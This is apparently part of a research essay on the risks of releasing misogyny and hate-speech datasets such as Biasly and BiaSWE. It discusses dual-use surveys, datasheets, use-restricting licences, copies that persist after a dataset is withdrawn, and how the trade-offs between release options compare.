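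Zaghouani and colleagues offer less support for their belief that the benefits outweigh the risks. They did not train a detector or have people label individual posts as hateful or harmless, and many of the posts are news reports or arguments against racism. The dataset may well help researchers study how people discuss discrimination, but its usefulness for stopping abuse is untested.

The first and third arguments are also in tension. If everyone already knows about a weakness, attackers learn little from its publication, but so do defenders. The benefit then has to come from the labelled examples, which developers can use for training even if they know their detector's flaws. The emoji experiment is good evidence that such training can help, but Biasly has no comparable result.

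Better detection can also cause harm. Goldzycher and colleagues point out that governments could adapt moderation methods for surveillance and censorship. But they argue that abandoning moderation research would leave the targets of hate, particularly minorities, without protection.

### Kaffee and colleagues' survey and checklist

Kaffee and colleagues define dual use as the deliberate, malicious reuse of work whose makers meant no harm. The reuse must harm people, particularly members of marginalised groups. The definition excludes accidental harms, such as those caused by a translation system that handles gender badly, and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

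They developed the definition with the help of an anonymous online survey, open from April to June 2022. They advertised the survey on Twitter, professional mailing lists and Reddit. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed it, and the published results cover only them. Most worked in universities. They were mainly in Europe and North America, and four were in Asia or Africa.

| Finding | Share |
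|---|---|
| Consider dual use somewhat or very important to their research | 77% |
| Think about it often or always | 46% |
| Take no steps to prevent misuse of their work | 31.8% |
| Choose tasks that they believe are less open to misuse | 22.7% |
| Feel positive about their institution's support | 37.5% |

These figures are rough because so few people answered. Even in a random sample of 48 people, the 77% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. This sample was not random, and Kaffee and colleagues expect that people interested in misuse were more likely to finish the survey, although one unsympathetic respondent wrote, "Please don't ruin science." If they are right, the share of all researchers who take no steps may be higher than 31.8%.

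The respondents mostly discussed misuse while planning a project or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Kaffee and colleagues note that harms are often easier to identify once the dataset or model exists. For example, the 4chan collection had been out for about two years when Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on it. An ethics statement written at submission cannot cover what people later do with the data, and authors seldom have a reason to update it.

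Kaffee and colleagues propose a checklist of eight questions for authors. It works as follows for a corpus that pairs misogynistic texts with rewrites.

| Question, shortened | Answer for a paired misogyny corpus |
|---|---|
| Did you state the intended use? | Easy to do; the Biasly paper does |
| Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes, for example to scan employees' messages |
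| Could it have a military use? | No obvious one |
| Could it help someone harm or oppress a group? | Yes, women |
| Could it help someone manipulate people? | Possibly, by adding slight bias to neutral texts |
| Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | Depends on the team |
| Did your institution's ethics training cover misuse? | Depends on the institution |
| Did an ethics board review and approve it for dual use? | Depends on the institution |

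The surveillance question raises a risk that the Biasly warning leaves out. Biasly's makers had in mind a tool that suggests better wording for workplace emails, but such a tool could also report the writer to an employer.

The checklist is less useful for deciding whether to release the corpus. Almost any collection of abuse could help someone harm a group, so the 867 Polish comments and the 134.5 million posts from 4chan would get the same answer. None of its questions cover how likely the misuse is, or what the release adds to what people can already do. Kaffee and colleagues describe the checklist as a starting point for discussion, and it works well as one. An author who wanted to estimate the risk would do better with the six steps that Kapoor and colleagues recommend.

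### Openness and restraint

The best evidence for releasing datasets is what other people have done with them. For EDOS, 599 accounts signed up for access, and the final ranking for detecting sexism included 84 systems. The best had a macro-F1 of 0.875, compared with 0.824 for the organisers' strongest baseline. These scores come from the dataset's own test set, so the gain could be smaller on other sites. But a single team working in private could hardly have tried so many approaches.

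Open data also lets outsiders find mistakes. When the EDOS organisers examined the comments that all ten top systems got wrong, they found errors in their own labels. Biasly's experts often disagreed about what counts as misogyny, so other researchers need the individual judgements to check whether a reported improvement is real. They also need the test data to replicate a detector's results.

Small platforms lose the most when datasets are kept secret. Vidgen and colleagues employed twenty annotators over four months and say the project would have been impossible without special software that returned a detector's results quickly. A large company could pay for that, but a volunteer-run forum has to use what others have released or rely on a commercial service that can close, as Perspective is about to.

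Kaffee and colleagues also review the practical objections to forbidding research. They cite Marchant and Pope (2009), who argue that a country cannot enforce such a ban abroad, that laws quickly fall behind the science, and that nobody can reliably predict which findings will prove harmful. Marchant and Pope would rather prohibit misuse, which is harder for subtle misogyny than for most harms because a condescending comment is usually legal and its writer is often anonymous.

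One argument for restraint in releasing a misogyny corpus is that any extra abuse would be directed at women who had no say in the decision, while the researchers gain a publication and citations. The researchers also cannot undo a release once other people have copied the files.

Ordinary ethics review does little to correct this imbalance. According to Kaffee and colleagues, review boards focus on harm to study participants, who in machine learning are typically the annotators. That focus leaves out a woman who later receives disguised abuse, because she was not a participant. Kaffee and colleagues describe one proposed remedy, a separate board that would consider a project's effects on society when researchers apply for funding. In a trial, the board's comments influenced the proposals.

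All 19 EDOS annotators were women, chosen partly so that the people most affected by sexism would have a role in the work. The team surveyed them about their well-being at the end, but the EDOS statement does not mention asking them whether to publish the data, or in what form. None of the other statements describes consulting the targets of abuse about release.

Withholding the data can also harm the same women if it means nobody can build a better detector, so consulting them is more useful than assuming they would want it withheld. This need not be difficult. Röttger and colleagues consulted people from organisations that deal with online hate when they designed HateCheck, and a team with a misogyny corpus could ask a similar group whether to release it.

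## Datasheets, licences and restricted access

A team publishing a misogyny corpus can document what the data is for, forbid certain uses in a licence, limit who gets the files or withhold some of the data. Documentation mostly helps honest people avoid mistakes. A licence gives the owner a legal claim against someone who breaks its terms. Only restrictions on access or content obstruct someone who does not care about the rules.

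### What a datasheet would have to include

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea of a datasheet from electronics, where every component comes with a document describing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their questions range from why a dataset was made to how it is distributed and maintained. They want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the answers can still change the project. They worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no.

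The table shortens some of the questions and gives the answers that a corpus like Biasly would need.

| Question | Answer for a paired misogyny corpus |
|---|---|
| What is the dataset for? | Training and testing detectors, and tools that suggest better wording |
| Does it contain errors or noise? | How often annotators disagreed, and how many rewrites still contain misogyny |
| Has anyone used it for a task already? | Which classifiers the team tested, at what thresholds, and what share of the misogyny each one missed |
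| Could its contents cause harm later, and what can users do about it? | Rewrites that keep some misogyny can teach a detector to miss it, so users should remove or relabel them |
| Which tasks are unsuitable? | Writing or disguising misogyny, adding bias to neutral text, monitoring employees |
| How will the team distribute it, and on what terms? | Who can have the files, and which licence covers the passages, labels and rewrites |
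| Who maintains it? | Whom to tell about errors or misuse, and what happens to old versions |

On Biasly's download page, Sheppard and colleagues explain that a rewrite may reduce the misogyny or remove it entirely, and they give email addresses for questions. They do not say how many rewrites only reduce it, or advise users to filter those out.

Some of the datasheet answers that would help a defender most, such as which passages a classifier misses and which rewrites lower the score while keeping the prejudice, could also help someone evade the classifier. Reporting how many passages the classifier missed is safer than listing them. If a datasheet reported that a classifier missed 70% of the subtle passages at a threshold of 0.8, a forum could use that figure to choose a different classifier. An evader would learn little from it, since researchers have said publicly for years that classifiers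 miss subtle abuse. The dataset team could send the list of missed passages to the classifier's developer.

This compromise doesn't work for the partial rewrites, because honest users need to know which ones they are. Anyone with the Biasly files can find them by sorting on the severity scores. If a datasheet didn't mention the partial rewrites, careless users would miss the problem, but a malicious user could still find them.

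Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that creators cannot anticipate every misuse. They want datasheets to help users avoid "unintentional misuse", which is a narrower aim than preventing abuse. A datasheet could stop a developer from training a detector on badly labelled rewrites, but is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to insult women.

### Boyd's experiment with engineers

A datasheet helps even honest users only if they read it and act on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested this with 23 people who worked with machine learning, some of them students. They received a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted software to recognise repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour on its security cameras. Each participant had about 25 minutes to plan how to use a sample of 171 photographs, thinking aloud while they worked.

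Boyd had deliberately unbalanced the sample. About 71% of the photographs appeared to show men and 89% white people, which could make the software less accurate for everyone else. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that described the imbalance and noted that the people in the photographs might not have agreed to their use.

Ten of the eleven people given the datasheet read at least part of it. Seven of the eleven raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the twelve who had no datasheet. This is encouraging but weak evidence that datasheets help. If they made no difference, a random split of the same 23 people would still favour the datasheet group by at least this much about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The other three were looking at the photographs or the chain's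 request.

The timing may also have mattered, because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when racial bias in policing was constantly in the news. Subtle misogyny in a text file might be much easier to overlook.

One participant joked about how irrelevant most of the datasheet was, then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it and said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." So a datasheet may be useful even where the team has to answer that it has not done the work.

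Direct questions also worked well. Of the twelve people who had raised no problems while working, eleven named one in the interview afterwards, seven of them only when Boyd asked about legal or ethical issues. Boyd suggests that just asking engineers about such issues during development could help a lot. Before giving users the files, dataset publishers could similarly ask them on the download page what might go wrong with their project.

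### How people fill in dataset cards

Hugging Face's version of a datasheet is the dataset card, the text on a dataset's download page. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that only 28% of the 6,758 datasets on the site in July 2022 had cards with content. They then read a random sample of 321 cards. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, had any content in 9% of them, and at that rate about one in 40 of all the datasets had anything written there.

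Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, repeated the count in March 2023 with 24,065 datasets and found that 31% had cards with content. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. But even in the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, the considerations section made up only 2.1% of the text, compared with 70% for descriptions of the data and its structure.

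The template's design may be partly to blame. While developing their questions, Gebru and colleagues noticed that product teams were likely to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so they spread those questions through the datasheet. Hugging Face's template puts social impact, biases and limitations in a single section, which people leave empty more often than any other. None of the section's three headings is directly about misuse.

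More recent figures also show that dataset documentation rarely covers unsuitable uses. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared several sites that host datasets. Creators very often described the tasks their data had already been used for, but only a couple of datasets on Hugging Face came with a list of uses to avoid. No dataset on any of the sites had an analysis of its potential impact on the people in it. Model documentation may be better, since *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a section on out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 of 100 model cards, though the samples are too different for a close comparison.

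Biasly's page is typical in not listing unsuitable uses. The omission is still surprising, because the team had already written the warning for its paper and could have copied it to the page.

Other teams may find datasheets harder to write. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* is an interview study in which 14 practitioners at one large technology company answered questions from the datasheet. According to a summary in *Open Datasheets* by Cintron Roman, Vaughan and colleagues (2023), the practitioners struggled to see how the questions related to responsible AI and to work out what someone unfamiliar with their data would need to know about it.

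Cintron Roman and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a web tool that automatically fills in a datasheet's technical details and saves the datasheet in a machine-readable format. A company could then screen out datasets whose stated limits conflict with its policies. This would make it harder for an honest company to overlook a restriction on a misogyny corpus, provided the corpus's makers had written one.

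### Licences that forbid harmful uses

A licence can turn a request into a legal obligation. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) propose licences that let people use AI technology only if they avoid specified harmful uses. They consider this less extreme than withholding the technology, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. The licence identifies the owner, the user, the property and the restrictions. For a paired misogyny corpus, the licence could prohibit using the data to generate or disguise abuse, and prohibit passing the files to others.

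The owner then has to enforce the licence, which means detecting a breach and then going to court or private arbitration. Contractor and colleagues say that anyone who chooses this approach must be prepared to do so. Enforcement might work against a company that advertised a product built on the corpus, but it would rarely work against the person in the Biasly warning, who may be anonymous and whose condescending comments would contain no trace of the dataset.

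Research datasets often come with a ban on commercial use, but this would not cover most online harassment of women, because it isn't commercial. An owner can also license only the rights it has. Biasly's team wrote the labels and rewrites, but the passages come from films, so it is unclear how much of the corpus the team's licence could control.

A dataset's licence may also fail to restrict models trained on the data. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) looked at MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft face-recognition photo dataset licensed only for non-commercial research. They found 21 public code repositories offering models trained on it. Only three kept the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 allowed commercial use under their licences. Whether this broke Microsoft's terms is uncertain, because the licence was unclear about trained models.

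This gap would be serious for a corpus like Biasly, because a finished rewriting model would help unskilled people more than the data would. Peng and colleagues advise creators to state whether their restrictions apply to models, and to require permission for any derivative not on an approved list.

### Copies that outlive a withdrawal

Makers can withdraw a dataset if its release turns out badly, but this may not achieve much. Peng and colleagues examined nearly 1,000 papers citing MS-Celeb-1M and two similar datasets, Labeled Faces in the Wild and DukeMTMC, a set of videos recorded on Duke University's campus. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrew them in 2019 after criticism of how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

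Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after the datasets were taken down. Peng and colleagues sampled about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset and counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in papers published in 2020, including uses of derivatives. If the samples were typical, the totals for that year were around 275 and 370. In a blog post on the same research, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they report at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal.

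People could still download the original MS-Celeb-1M from two archive sites. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. GPT-4chan also remained available elsewhere after Hugging Face blocked it.

The withdrawals also left honest users confused. Microsoft told the press that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave users no reason to delete their copies. The dataset's licence disappeared along with its website, so people who still had the images could no longer check the terms. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking research-ethics rules, but not through the dataset's official channels.

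These counts are lower bounds and cover only published research, where authors usually name their data. Peng and colleagues leave malicious users outside the scope of their recommendations. A person preparing to disguise abuse would presumably be even less likely than a researcher to respect a withdrawal. Biasly's text files are also much easier to copy and store than a large collection of photographs.

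Peng and colleagues conclude that creators should keep watching how people use a dataset and update its documentation, licence or access rules as new problems appear. The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild added a disclaimer about commercial use more than a decade after its release. But this work has no obvious end, and dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that the research community already undervalues what they do.

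### BiaSWE's release

BiaSWE, the Swedish corpus that used Biasly's guidelines as a model, came out on different terms.

| | Biasly | BiaSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,000 film passages | 450 forum posts |
| Rewrites | 2,977 | None |
| Severity scores | Originals and rewrites, 0 to 1,000 | Originals only, 1 to 10 |
| Licence | None on its page in April 2025 | Creative Commons CC BY 4.0 |
| Access | Users log in and share contact details | No conditions on its card |
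| Unsuitable uses | None listed | None listed |

BiaSWE's licence permits almost any use as long as users credit the source. The dataset card, *About BiaSWE*, describes the corpus as a proof of concept for detecting misogyny and reducing bias in language models. It includes a content warning and explains that the team anonymised the posts by hand. The card lists no access conditions, but downloading the files may still require a login, because a project can set that condition elsewhere.

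Kukk and colleagues do not discuss misuse either, but the lack of restrictions is easier to defend for BiaSWE than it would be for Biasly. The Swedish corpus is small and has no rewrites from which anyone could learn to soften a remark. Kukk and colleagues also say that their keyword search biased the selection towards explicit misogyny, which classifiers are better at catching.

The data release includes the list of 118 search terms used to build the corpus. In principle, a writer could use the list to learn which words attract attention. But other researchers need it to extend the corpus or to see what the search would have missed, and anyone who reads the forum could guess many of the terms.

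Neither project's terms prohibited the misuse that Sheppard and colleagues describe. Either team could add a short list of forbidden uses with very little effort, although it would mainly affect people already willing to follow it.

### Comparing the release options

The next team to build a paired corpus could choose a stricter form of release.

| Option | Whom it deters | Cost to honest researchers | Evidence |
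|---|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nobody | None | Kilcher trained GPT-4chan on an openly released collection |
| Gated access with contact details | People who want to stay anonymous and won't give a false name | A few minutes and some privacy | Biasly had 83 downloads in a month behind its gate, but there is no figure without the gate for comparison |
| Review of each applicant | People with no plausible research purpose | Days of waiting, and possible rejection | Peng and colleagues recommend it for riskier data but did not test it |
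| Withholding the rewrites | People who want to train a rewriting model | No training or testing on pairs | Sen and colleagues' results give an idea of the cost |
| Withholding the severity scores | People looking for rewrites that keep the misogyny | No way to filter those rewrites out | Biasly was released with its scores, so it offers no test |
| Private test server | Anyone who needs the texts themselves | No training data, and no way to check the labels | Biasly's texts are already out, so it offers no test |

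Gated access deters people only if they expect to be linked to what they do later, and they are unlikely to expect that for a condescending comment posted months afterwards. The list of people given access would be more useful for telling honest users about a correction or withdrawal, which the makers of MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC had no easy way to do.

Reviewing applicants is stricter, but like a classifier, it can produce more false positives than true ones when the cases it looks for are rare. At 83 downloads a month, Biasly might receive about 1,000 requests a year. Suppose five come from malicious people, and a reviewer rejects four of them along with 5% of the honest applicants. The reviewer would then turn away about 50 honest people and, at half an hour per request, spend 500 hours doing it. The honest people most likely to be rejected are probably students and volunteer moderators,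 who have no institution to vouch for them.

Withholding the rewrites would remove most of what Biasly offers beyond an ordinary labelled dataset, for attackers and defenders alike. The loss to defenders could be modest, since training on such rewrites helped Sen and colleagues' detector catch more sexist posts but also produced many more false positives. Researchers building tools that suggest better wording would lose more, because they need each original text paired with its rewrite.

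Withholding only the severity scores seems likely to do more harm than good. It would make the partial rewrites harder to find, but a patient reader could still identify them. Developers could no longer filter them out automatically and might train detectors to treat them as harmless.

Researchers can upload a detector to a private test server, which runs it on hidden texts and returns its recall and precision. Nobody outside the team sees the texts, which also prevents developers from training on them by accident. But outsiders cannot check the labels for mistakes, and even a carefully labelled dataset such as EDOS contained some. Someone must also pay for the server and keep it running, and its owner may close it, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective API.

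A team could combine these options by openly releasing the originals, the labels and the rewrites that annotators scored as free of misogyny, and sharing the partial rewrites only with reviewed applicants who are testing classifiers. By the annotators' scores, at most about 2,450 of Biasly's 2,977 rewrites would qualify for open release. Most honest users would lose little, because they should not use the partial rewrites as harmless training examples anyway.

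This arrangement would still leave some risk, because annotators may have overlooked misogyny in their own rewrites and someone could train a model on the clean pairs in reverse. The arrangement has to be in place before the first download. People already have Biasly's complete files, so the team can no longer hold back the partial rewrites.
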